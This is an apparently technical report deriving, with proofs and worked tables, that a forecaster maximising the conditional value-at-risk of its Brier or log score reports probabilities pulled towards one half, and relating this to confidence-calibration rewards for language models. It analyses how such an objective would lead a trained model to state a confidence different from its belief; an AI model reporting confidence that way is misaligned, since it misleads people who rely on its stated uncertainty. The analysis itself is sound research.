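# Training forecasters on the worst cases: conditional value-at-risk of Brier and log scores

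## Scoring rules and conditional value-at-risk: the two ingredients

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a stated probability based on the outcome. Meteorologists first used scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists, forecasting tournaments and developers of language models have since adopted them. The rules in common use are proper, meaning that a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by stating a probability other than the one it believes.

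That guarantee applies to the average score. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure of risk from finance, replaces the average over all outcomes with the average over the worst fraction of them. A forecaster that maximises the CVaR of its score generally has reason to report something other than its belief. For a yes/no event, under the two most common scoring rules, its best report moves towards one half as the fraction shrinks, and reaches it before the fraction reaches zero. After that, small changes in belief no longer change the report.

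### The score of a probability

A forecaster, either a person or a model, has a belief p, the probability it assigns to an event such as rain tomorrow. It reports r, and the report is honest when r = p. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and the forecaster receives the score S(r, y). Higher scores are better throughout.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is minus the squared distance between report and outcome:

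S(r, 1) = −(1 − r)²  and  S(r, 0) = −r²

The log score, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what actually happened:

S(r, 1) = ln r  and  S(r, 0) = ln(1 − r)

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score. In practice, the two scores differ at the extremes. The Brier score never falls below −1, but a forecaster that assigns probability 1 to an event that doesn't happen gets a log score of minus infinity.

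The running example is a forecaster that believes an event has probability p = 0.8. If it reports 0.8, its Brier score is −0.04 and its log score is −0.22 when the event happens. When the event does not happen, the scores are −0.64 and −1.61.

Why is 0.8 the right thing for it to say? Under belief p the average Brier score of a report r is −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², and the average log score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Their derivatives in r are

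Brier: 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r)

log: p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / [r(1 − r)]

Both slopes are positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the average peaks only at r = p. A score with this property is called strictly proper. The score −|y − r| is not strictly proper, because its average has the constant slope 2p − 1, and the forecaster with belief 0.8 would do best to report 1.

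Later arguments lean on one more function. The best expected score G(q) is the average score that a forecaster with belief q gets by reporting q. For the Brier score it is −q(1 − q), and for the log score it is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the negative of Shannon's entropy. Both curves are convex, with the value 0 at certainty and their lowest point at one half, where G is −0.25 for Brier and −0.69 for log. (Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, so their entropy H is −G and their curves bend the other way. Both sign conventions are alive in the literature.)

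G contains the whole scoring rule. By a characterisation due to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), which takes this form for smooth G,

S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r)

On the tangent to G at the report r, the height at 1 is the score if the event happens, the height at 0 is the score if it doesn't, and the height at p is the average score under belief p. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so a dishonest report always has an average score below G(p). For the Brier score, the shortfall is exactly (p − r)². The forecaster in the running example averages −0.16 when honest, and reporting one half lowers that average by 0.09. But the tangent at one half is horizontal, so that report earns the same score whether or not the event happens, which matters a great deal under CVaR though little under the ordinary average.

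### Why language models now receive such scores

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an abstention gets the same reward as a confident mistake. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise argues that this reward encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. Both papers have the model state a confidence alongside its answer, and they score that confidence with a proper rule. The yes/no event is then "this answer is correct", and the stated confidence is the report r.

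Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the correctness reward when training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, the model trained on correctness alone had an error of 0.37 and the model with the added Brier term 0.03, at nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). The model trained on correctness alone also had a Brier penalty of 0.37. A model that is right 63% of the time and claims certainty on every answer would score exactly 0.37 on both measures.

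The trained model's low calibration error would prove little on its own, since a model could reach zero by stating 0.62 every time. But that constant report would have a Brier penalty of about 0.24, and the trained model's penalty was 0.21. Its stated confidence therefore carried some information, though not much, about which answers were right.

*RL-ARC* (2026), part of a growing body of similar work, also bases its reward on the Brier score, and uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and lists Brier and log rewards in the form given above. One method it describes clips the log score, which removes the infinite penalty. It also mentions uses for stated confidence beyond grading, such as detecting hallucinated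 answers and forecasting events, which all depend on the stated confidence matching the model's belief.

### Averaging over the worst cases

CVaR is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, so it lies between the plain average and the worst case. The older measure in finance, value-at-risk, is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, object that it ignores how large the losses beyond that point are. (Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, up to a sign.) Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, criticizes the plain average by asking who would accept a building that meets its safety limits only on average. But a design that must survive everything imaginable may not exist.

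Some developers apply the same reasoning to language models by fine-tuning them on the CVaR of the reward. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that many very safe responses can offset a few severely harmful ones in an average, which is a poor trade-off in medical or legal advice.

Let R be a random reward, and arrange its possible values from worst to best along a line of length 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of R at tail level α is the average reward over the first α of the line, which holds the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible reward as α approaches 0.

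With a yes/no event there are just two stretches, and the cut at α will usually fall inside one of them. Only the part to the left of the cut counts. Rockafellar describes this as splitting the probability atom. Take the running example at α = 0.5, with the honest report and the Brier score. The bad outcome (no event, score −0.64) has probability 0.2 and goes into the tail whole. That leaves 0.3 of the tail to fill, and it comes out of the 0.8 that belongs to the good outcome, with score −0.04. Hence

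CVaR = [0.2 × (−0.64) + 0.3 × (−0.04)] / 0.5 = −0.28

against a mean of −0.16. At α = 0.2 or below, the bad outcome fills the tail and CVaR is −0.64.

Many papers, including Liu and colleagues', skip the split and write CVaR as the mean of R given that R is no higher than its α-quantile. This is correct for continuous rewards but wrong in the example, where the 0.5-quantile is −0.04. Both outcomes lie at or below that value, so the "tail" average is −0.16, the plain mean. The same happens at every α above 0.2, and at 0.2 itself the result drops suddenly to −0.64. Acerbi and Tasche warn against using this shortcut for discrete outcomes. The definition with the split varies continuously in α.

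Papers differ on whether the CVaR level is the probability inside the tail, as α is here, or outside it. Finance papers mostly work with losses and use the probability outside the tail, so their "95% CVaR" is α = 0.05 here. Rockafellar also does this, but the bound he prints for the reweighting formula below, 1/α, fits the convention used here and not his own.

### Two ways to compute it

The threshold formula replaces sorting with a search over a single number t:

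CVaR = max over t of [ t − E(t − R)⁺ / α ]

Here (x)⁺ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising t by a small amount δ adds δ to the expression and subtracts δ/α times the combined probability of the outcomes already below t. The expression stops increasing once that probability reaches α, so the best t is at the edge of the tail. In the example, the edge is t = −0.04. The bad outcome is 0.6 below it and has probability 0.2, so the expression equals −0.04 − (0.2 × 0.6)/0.5, which is again −0.28.

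Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved the formula for losses, with a minimum in place of the maximum, assuming that the distribution has no jumps. The distribution of a yes/no event consists entirely of jumps, but their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to discrete outcomes, so the formula applies here.

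The reweighting form looks at the same quantity from the side of the probabilities:

CVaR = min over q of the average of R under q

The minimum is taken over all beliefs q that give each outcome at most 1/α times its probability under p. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states this bound for rewards, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) gives the equivalent for costs, with a maximum instead of a minimum. Intuitively, someone who uses CVaR distrusts their own probabilities and takes the average under the least favourable belief that the bound permits.

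For a yes/no event, the bound becomes two inequalities, q ≤ p/α and 1 − q ≤ (1 − p)/α. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the chance that the event does not happen can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.4, so q ranges from 0.6 to 1. The least favourable q for a report of 0.8 is 0.6, and 0.6 × (−0.04) + 0.4 × (−0.64) is again −0.28. This formula is the more useful of the two for what follows because it turns a question about tails into one about averages under a shifted belief, where G applies.

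### A different question with a similar name

A well-known negative result about CVaR in forecasting research concerns a different problem from the one in this report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, considers a forecaster who must state a CVaR, such as a bank estimating its average loss on the worst days. He proves that no scoring function gives the best average score if and only if the stated number is the true CVaR. Such functions do exist for means and quantiles.

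In that problem the forecaster reports an estimate of a CVaR and optimises an ordinary average, whereas here the forecaster reports a probability and maximises the CVaR of its Brier or log score. Gneiting's theorem neither implies nor rules out the drift towards one half.

### The running example under both objectives

For the forecaster with belief 0.8, three possible reports compare as follows.

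| Score | Report | Event happens | Event fails | Average | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Brier | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Brier | 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Log | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Log | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 | −0.78 |
| Log | 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.54 | −0.98 |

Under either score, the honest report has the best average, but a report of 0.5 scores better on the worst half of outcomes.

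The argument for using CVaR in safety work depends on low rewards being failures, such as a harmful answer or a collapsed building. But a forecaster can get a low score without making a mistake. One that believes an event has probability 0.8, and reports 0.8, expects to score −0.64 one time in five, when the event doesn't happen. At α = 0.5, CVaR still weights that outcome at twice its probability.

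## The best report under CVaR of the Brier score

For the forecaster with belief 0.8, 0.5 had the highest CVaR at α = 0.5 of the three reports compared, but 0.6, which was not among them, does better. To find the best report for any belief and any tail level, we can repeat for CVaR the slope calculation that showed the Brier score to be proper. We have to treat reports above and below one half separately, because the worse outcome is different on each side. Throughout, the tail covers the outcome of a single event, and the belief p stays fixed.

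### Deriving the report

Suppose first that the belief p and the report r are both at least 1/2. The Brier score is −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't, so "no" is the worse outcome, except at r = 1/2, where the two scores are equal. "No" has probability 1 − p and enters the tail first.

If 1 − p is at least α, the tail consists entirely of "no" outcomes. CVaR is then −r², which gets worse as r rises, so the best report in this range is the lowest one, 1/2.

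If 1 − p is less than α, "no" fills a share w = (1 − p)/α of the tail, and "yes" fills the rest:

CVaR = −w r² − (1 − w)(1 − r)²

This is the ordinary average Brier score of a forecaster whose belief is 1 − w. Its slope in r is 2(1 − w − r), so the peak is at

r = 1 − w = 1 − (1 − p)/α

provided that this number is at least one half. If it is smaller, CVaR falls over the whole range and the best report is again 1/2.

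For reports r below one half, "yes" is the worse outcome, so it fills a share p/α of the tail, or all of it if p/α exceeds 1. CVaR is then the average Brier score under a belief equal to that share. Since p is at least one half, that belief is too, at every α. CVaR therefore rises as r increases to 1/2, and no report below one half can beat r = 1/2.

For beliefs below one half, the same argument works with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The full map from belief to best report is:

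| Belief p | Best report |
|---|---|
| below α/2 | p/α |
| from α/2 to 1 − α/2 | 1/2 |
| above 1 − α/2 | 1 − (1 − p)/α |

The forecaster divides its probability for the less likely outcome by α and reports the result, capped at one half, as that outcome's probability. With α = 0.5, a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.6, and a belief of 0.2 becomes a report of 0.4.

The reweighting formula gives the same answer. If a forecaster judges each report by the least favourable belief in a set, its best report is the belief in that set where G is lowest. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, extends this result to a much wider class of preferences. For p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the set runs from 0.6 to 1, and G is lowest at 0.6.

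### The running example at every tail level

For the forecaster with belief 0.8, the map gives these reports:

| α | Best report | Its average score | Its CVaR | CVaR of the honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.160 | −0.160 | −0.160 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | −0.163 | −0.188 | −0.190 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | −0.178 | −0.222 | −0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.200 | −0.240 | −0.280 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.340 |
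| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.640 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.640 |

The best report is 0.5 at α = 0.4 and at every smaller α. For this to happen, "no" has to fill only half of the tail, not all of it as it does at α = 0.2. At α = 0.4, the tail holds a probability of 0.2 from "no" and 0.2 from "yes", so the two outcomes are equally likely within the tail and the best report is 0.5.

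For a general belief, the report reaches one half at

α = 2 · min(p, 1 − p)

which is positive for every belief other than 0 and 1. The collapse is therefore not something that happens only in the worst-case limit. A forecaster with belief 0.99 has a threshold of 0.02. At α = 0.05 it should report 0.8, and at α = 0.02 it should report 0.5. Only complete certainty escapes: a forecaster with belief 1 gives "no" a probability of zero, and zero divided by α is still zero.

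A small change in belief changes the best report a lot when the forecaster is nearly certain. At α = 0.05, lowering the belief from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.6. The best report is 0.5 for every belief from 0.975 down to 0.025, so a reader can't tell those beliefs apart.

The incentive to report dishonestly is also strong. At α = 0.1, switching from the honest report of 0.8 to 0.5 worsens the average score from −0.16 to −0.25 but improves CVaR, which the forecaster maximises, from −0.64 to −0.25.

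The quantile shortcut, which skips the split, would hide all this. For belief 0.8, it makes the honest report look optimal at every α above 0.2, and at α = 0.2 the best report jumps from 0.8 to 0.5. Someone who used the shortcut to check the incentives at α = 0.3 would find nothing wrong, although the best report under true CVaR is already 0.5 there.

### Why the report stops at one half

As α falls from 1 to 0.4, the forecaster with belief 0.8 reports the share of "yes" in the tail. At α = 0.3, the tail for a report just above one half is one-third "yes", so why doesn't the forecaster report 1/3?

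At r = 1/3, "yes" becomes the worse outcome. Its probability of 0.8 is enough to fill the whole tail, so CVaR is −(2/3)², or about −0.44, much worse than the −0.25 at one half. "Yes" also fills the tail for any other report below one half. Above one half, "no" is the worse outcome, and it makes up too much of the tail for a higher report to improve CVaR.

On a graph of CVaR against the report, this change of places is a kink at r = 1/2. The slope just to the left of one half depends on the share of "yes" in the tail when "yes" is worse, and the slope just to the right depends on the share of "no" when "no" is worse. For belief 0.8 they are:

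| α | Slope just below 1/2 | Slope just above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.8 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +1 | −0.33 |
| 0.2 or less | +1 | −1 |

The curve has no kink under the ordinary average. The kink appears as soon as α drops below 1, but at first the curve still rises on both sides of it, less steeply on the right. At α = 0.4 the slope on the right reaches zero and the kink becomes the peak. Below α = 0.4 the peak is a sharp corner, so a small change in belief changes the slopes on either side without moving the peak. A smooth peak, like the one under the ordinary average, shifts with every change in belief.

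A betting interpretation may make this easier to see. If the forecaster moves its report from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, its score changes from −0.25 to

−0.25 + ε − ε²  if the event happens

−0.25 − ε − ε²  if it does not

For small ε, reporting 1/2 + ε instead of 1/2 is very nearly an even-money bet of size ε on the event. A forecaster that maximises its average score and believes the event has probability 0.8 expects to gain about 0.6ε, so it accepts the bet. CVaR at α = 0.3 gives the losing outcome a weight of two-thirds, so the same bet is worth about −0.33ε. The opposite bet, reporting 1/2 − ε, is worth about −ε. A forecaster that uses CVaR therefore refuses both bets, however small the stake, even though it believes the first has an 80% chance of winning.

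Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, find the same corner in a broader theory of choice. In their model, a person gives an event one weight when it brings the better payment and another when it brings the worse. A pessimist puts extra weight on whichever outcome is worse. They show that under the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score plus 1, a report of 0.5 is best whenever the event and its complement each get a weight below one half when they bring the better payment. The objective has no derivative at that report, so setting the slope to zero doesn't find it. They relate the effect to the bid–ask spread in markets, where a trader will neither buy nor sell at prices within some range.

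CVaR fits this model. It gives "yes" a weight of 1 − (1 − p)/α when "yes" is the better outcome, and "no" a weight of 1 − p/α when "no" is the better outcome, with negative values replaced by zero. Both weights are below one half exactly when α/2 < p < 1 − α/2. Outside that range, the formula of Kothiyal and colleagues for a person who values money linearly sets the report equal to the weight, which reproduces the outer pieces of the map. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* likewise concludes that someone who weights outcomes by rank will report those weights instead of a belief.

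The flat range can be much narrower in models of this kind. For one weighting function, Kothiyal and colleagues plot a report that stays at 0.5 for beliefs from 0.43 to 0.57. A CVaR forecaster has a flat range of that width at a tail level α of about 0.87, and a range from 0.25 to 0.75 at α = 0.5.

### How this differs from ordinary risk aversion

Researchers have long known that caution pulls reports towards one half. Winkler and Murphy studied the effect of risk aversion on scoring rules in 1970, and Liu and Saona (2026) give a simple example in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. An investor pays an analyst 100[1 − (r − x)²] for a forecast r of whether a project will succeed, where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The analyst believes that success has probability 0.75. An honest report earns 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average.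 A report of 0.5 always earns 75, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would prefer.

The payment is the Brier score multiplied by 100, plus 100. The scaling and the added constant don't change the best report under CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche show that adding a constant to every payment adds the same constant to the tail average, and that multiplying every payment by a positive number multiplies the tail average by the same number. The map therefore applies to this payment, and an analyst with belief 0.75 who used CVaR would report 0.5 at any α up to 0.5.

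The safe report beats the honest one at any α below two-thirds, but it isn't always the best report. At α = 0.6, the honest report has a CVaR of 72.9 and the safe report has 75, but a report of 0.583 has 75.7. The example shows why the honest report isn't the best one, but finding the best report requires the full derivation.

The distinction matters for the kind of risk aversion that Liu and Saona study, which uses an exponential utility function. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that a forecaster that maximises the expected value of a smooth, concave utility function shifts its report towards one half, and shifts it further the more risk averse it is. But for any belief strictly between one half and 1, the best report stays strictly between one half and the belief.

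They give a closed form for exponential utility with the log score. Writing k for the forecaster's risk aversion multiplied by the scale of the payments, the best report is

r = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(1 + k))]

With belief 0.8 this gives 0.667 at k = 1, 0.535 at k = 9 and 0.503 at k = 99. Even at k = 99 the report differs from one half, and a slightly higher belief would raise it slightly. But under CVaR, forecasters with beliefs 0.7 and 0.8 have the same best report when α is 0.4 or lower.

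The difference arises because the bet is small. A smooth utility function is almost a straight line over a short enough range, so its curvature hardly matters when the stake is tiny. A forecaster with such a utility function will therefore accept a small enough even-money bet on an event if it gives that event a probability above one half. But CVaR puts the same extra weight on the losing outcome no matter how small the stake is.

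For the same reason, shrinking the payments moves the best report back towards the belief in the exponential example, where it shrinks k, but doesn't change the best report under CVaR. Under CVaR, it shrinks the tail average of every report in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. A developer who multiplied the Brier reward by 0.01 would still get a report of 0.5 from the forecaster with belief 0.8 at α = 0.4, if that reward were the only one.

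## Why the log score gives the same report

The log score leads to the same best report as the Brier formula, from which the map from belief to report was derived, for every belief and every tail level. This holds even though the log penalty has no limit and changes much faster near certainty.

### Solving for the log score directly

Take the forecaster with belief 0.8 at α = 0.5. For reports above one half, "no" fills 0.4 of the tail, as it did under the Brier score. Hence

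CVaR = 0.4 ln(1 − r) + 0.6 ln r

and the slope in r is

0.6/r − 0.4/(1 − r) = (0.6 − r) / [r(1 − r)]

The slope is zero at r = 0.6, which was also the best report under the Brier score. The CVaR is −0.673 there, slightly better than the −0.693 at r = 0.5.

At other tail levels, 1 − 0.2/α replaces 0.6. When α is 0.4 or lower, this value is at most 1/2, so CVaR falls as r increases from 1/2 to 1. When r is below 1/2, the slope is positive at every α, as it was under the Brier score, so the best report is never below 1/2.

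The Brier slopes had the same numerators, multiplied by 2 instead of divided by r(1 − r). This is no accident. By the tangent formula, the average score of a report r under any belief q is G(r) + G′(r)(q − r), and its slope in r is

G″(r)(q − r)

The two scoring rules differ here only in G″, which is 2 for Brier and 1/[r(1 − r)] for log. Both are positive, so the choice of rule affects how steeply the average rises and falls but not where it peaks.

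### An honest answer to a different belief

The reweighting formula gives a more general explanation. CVaR is the lowest average score over the reweighted beliefs, which for a yes/no event form the interval

from 1 − (1 − p)/α to p/α

cut to fit between 0 and 1. Bookmakers use the same construction. In the pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse racing, the house multiplies the fair price of every bet by 1 + δ to secure a profit on average, as Montes, Miranda and Destercke, in *Pari-Mutuel Probabilities as an Uncertainty Model*, explain. Setting 1 + δ = 1/α turns their price limits into the interval above. At α = 0.5, a ticket that pays 1 if the event doesn't happen costs 0.4 instead of 0.2. A ticket on the event would cost 1.6, which the model caps at 1. Pelessoni, Vicig and Zaffalon (2009), in *The Pari-Mutuel Model*, derived Tail Value at Risk, another name for CVaR, from this betting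 scheme.

Let q* be the belief in the interval at which G is lowest. The best report is q*, and the proof takes two steps.

No report can have a CVaR above G(q*). A report's CVaR is its lowest average score over the interval, so it can't exceed the report's average score under q*. Because the score is strictly proper, that average is at most G(q*), and it equals G(q*) only if the report is q*.

The report q* does reach G(q*). Its average score under a belief q is the height at q of the tangent to G at q*. If q* is the left end of the interval, G is rising there, so the tangent slopes upwards and, within the interval, is lowest at q*. If q* is the right end, G is falling there, so the tangent slopes downwards and is again lowest at q*. If q* lies strictly inside the interval, the tangent is horizontal and every belief gives the same average, G(q*).

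In symbols, with A(r, q) for the average score of report r under belief q,

max over r of min over q of A(r, q) = min over q of max over r of A(r, q) = min over q of G(q)

On the left, the forecaster chooses a report and then faces the least favourable belief for it. In the middle, the belief comes first and the forecaster reports it honestly, earning G(q). Since the two orders give the same value, a forecaster that maximises CVaR makes the same report as an ordinary forecaster with belief q*.

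A symmetric rule is one that treats "yes" and "no" alike, so that G(q) = G(1 − q). If it is also strictly proper, G is lowest at one half and rises on both sides, which makes q* the point of the interval nearest to one half. The argument covers the Brier and log scores and any other rule of this kind, such as the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the report vector. For belief 0.8 under the log score:

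| α | Reweighted beliefs | Best report | Its CVaR | CVaR of the honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 only | 0.8 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 | −0.562 | −0.570 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | −0.673 | −0.778 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.916 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.147 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.609 |

The report stops at one half because the interval has reached the lowest point of G. Widening it further adds beliefs on the far side, where G is higher again.

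If the rule is not symmetric, the lowest point of G is some other minimax report m, and the best report is the point of the interval nearest to m. (A bonus that depends on the outcome moves m in this way.)

### Where the theorem comes from

For the log score, the idea that the most uncertain distribution in a set is also the safest to report goes back at least to Flemming Topsøe's 1979 work. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) extended it to general loss functions in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*. In their game, a decision maker chooses an action and an opponent called Nature chooses a distribution from a given set. Each loss function has its own generalised entropy, which for a scoring rule is −G. For a strictly proper rule, they prove that if the game has an equilibrium, the highest-entropy distribution in the set is also the report with the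 best worst-case average.

Their simplest existence theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and a bounded loss, so it covers the Brier score but not the log score. Their other theorems, which have different conditions, can cover unbounded losses. For CVaR of a yes/no event, the two-step proof above avoids the problem because q* is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p is, so the log score of q* is finite.

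One of their examples shows why strict properness matters. The decision maker guesses "yes" or "no", possibly at random, and loses 1 for a wrong guess. If r is the probability of guessing "yes", the expected loss is |y − r|, the earlier example of a score that is not strictly proper. When Nature may choose any distribution, the entropy is highest at 1/2. But every r does equally well against that distribution, so knowing the distribution doesn't identify the safe choice, r = 1/2. Under CVaR, a forecaster with belief 0.8 and this score would report 1 at every α above 0.4 and 1/2 at every α below it.

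Grünwald and Dawid's decision maker knows only that the true distribution lies in the set, whereas the CVaR forecaster has a definite belief and the set comes from the objective. The decision maker can therefore report 0.5 out of real ignorance, while the forecaster can report 0.5 despite believing 0.8. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should follow the minimax rule, and their theorem gives no reason to train a forecaster that way.

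Chambers (2008), in *Proper scoring rules for general decision models*, independently reached the same characterisation for a person who holds several priors and judges each option by its lowest expected payoff. He proved that such a person always announces one of the priors, and that for any prior in the set, some scoring rule makes the person announce it. The belief p is itself one of the reweighted beliefs, so some rule makes the forecaster with belief 0.8 report 0.8. A rule with its minimax report at 0.8 would do so at every α. But at α = 0.5 it would also make every forecaster with a belief between 0.4 and 0.9 report 0.8, so readers could infer little about the forecaster's belief from the report.

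Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019) give the most general version in *Proper scoring rules with general preferences*, the published successor to *Dual Scoring*. It doesn't require the forecaster to have a set of priors, or any probabilities at all. The forecaster's valuation of payments must be continuous, rise when every payment rises, and never rank a mixture of two payment schemes below both of them. Under any continuous, strictly proper rule, such a forecaster has exactly one best report. Each candidate distribution has a highest value that the forecaster could get from payments whose average under that distribution is at most G. The best report is the distribution for which this highest value is lowest.

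CVaR meets all three conditions because it is a minimum of ordinary averages over a set of beliefs. For valuations of this kind, the general procedure reduces to finding the belief in the set with the lowest G. For CVaR, the set consists of the reweighted beliefs. Chambers and colleagues warn that a best report may not exist for rules with infinite penalties, such as the log score, but the characterisation should hold when one exists.

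### CVaR as a way of weighting ranks

The weights that CVaR gives to the better and the worse outcome of a yes/no event make it a case of rank-dependent utility, a family of theories in which the weight of an outcome depends on its place in the order from worst to best. With any number of outcomes, the worst ones, with total probability x, together get the weight

min(x/α, 1)

and each outcome's own weight is the increase that it adds. At α = 0.5, three outcomes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, listed from worst to best, have weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

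Rank weights and sets of beliefs are different ideas in general. They coincide here because the slope of min(x/α, 1) never increases as x grows, so the function puts extra weight on the bad end. Montes and colleagues observe the matching property in the betting model, where the lowest permitted probability for an event is a convex function of the original probability. A rank-dependent forecaster that gave extra weight to its best outcomes would have no such set of beliefs, and the theorem about the lowest point of G wouldn't apply.

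Chambers also shows that no single scoring rule is proper for every member of a class of rank-weighting preferences that includes CVaR for yes/no events. This leaves open what a designer who knows α could do.

### What still differs between the scores

The same report is best under both scores, but the penalty for giving a different one depends on the score. For a forecaster with belief 0.8 at α = 0.1, the penalty for the honest report is roughly two and a half times the penalty for reporting one half under either score (−1.609 against −0.693 for log, −0.64 against −0.25 for Brier).

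That similarity disappears as beliefs become more extreme. Suppose α is small enough for "no" to fill the whole tail. At a belief of 0.99, the tail loss from reporting honestly is 3.9 times the loss from reporting one half under the Brier score, and 6.6 times under the log score. At 0.9999 the ratios are 4.0 and 13.3. The log ratio has no upper limit, but the Brier ratio cannot exceed 4 because the worst possible Brier score is −1 and a report of one half scores −0.25.

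The gap also matters at milder tail levels. With belief 0.99 and α = 0.1, the best report is 0.9 under either score. Switching to it from the honest report improves CVaR by 0.008 under Brier and 0.144 under log, which are about 3% and 21% of the penalty for reporting one half. A forecaster that ignores small improvements might therefore stay honest under the Brier score but not under the log score.

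The corner at one half is also sharper under the log score, because G″(1/2) is 4, compared with 2 under the Brier score. When the tail contains only "no" outcomes, raising the report slightly above one half lowers CVaR twice as fast under the log score as under the Brier score.

### More than two outcomes

With several possible outcomes, the log score has the same form. The Brier score becomes minus the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's reported probability and its actual value, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't.

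In the set of reweighted beliefs, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls the risk envelope, the probability of each outcome i is now at most pᵢ/α, where pᵢ is the forecaster's own probability for it. These caps on single outcomes are enough because, as Montes and colleagues prove, any distribution that satisfies them also satisfies the corresponding limits on groups of outcomes.

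As before, the best report is the point of the set where G is lowest. For the Brier score this means the smallest sum of squares, so the probabilities should be as equal as the caps allow. The solution is

report for outcome i = min(pᵢ/α, c)

with the level c chosen so that the reports add up to 1. It works like pouring one unit of water into connected tanks, where the tank for outcome i has height pᵢ/α. The water stands at the same level in every tank that isn't full.

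*Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (Vu, Destercke and Pichon, 2026) gives a formula for the probabilities with the highest Shannon entropy when each has a lower and an upper bound. Each probability equals a common level, or the nearest bound if that level falls outside its bounds. CVaR needs only the upper bounds, so the formula reduces to the one above, and the log score has the same solution as the Brier score.

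This agreement follows from Abbas's proof in *Maximum Entropy Distributions between Upper and Lower Bounds* that, with bounds on individual probabilities, the solution is the same for any objective that applies the same strictly concave function to each probability and sums the results. Both −Σq² and −Σ q ln q have this form. For symmetric rules whose G is not a sum, it is enough that a symmetric convex function never increases when a distribution becomes more even, as *Entropy of Independent Experiments, Revisited* (2017) states. The levelled report is the most even member of the set, meaning that, for every k, no other member has a smaller total for its k largest probabilities.

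Take a forecaster with beliefs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| α | Caps pᵢ/α | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.875, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.33, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

At α = 0.8, the forecaster lowers only the probability of the most likely outcome and raises each of the other two by a quarter of its original value. At α = 0.5, the forecaster reports the same probability for an outcome it considers 70% likely and one it considers 20% likely. Under the log score, this second report has a CVaR of −1.055, compared with −1.247 for the honest report and −1.099 for equal thirds.

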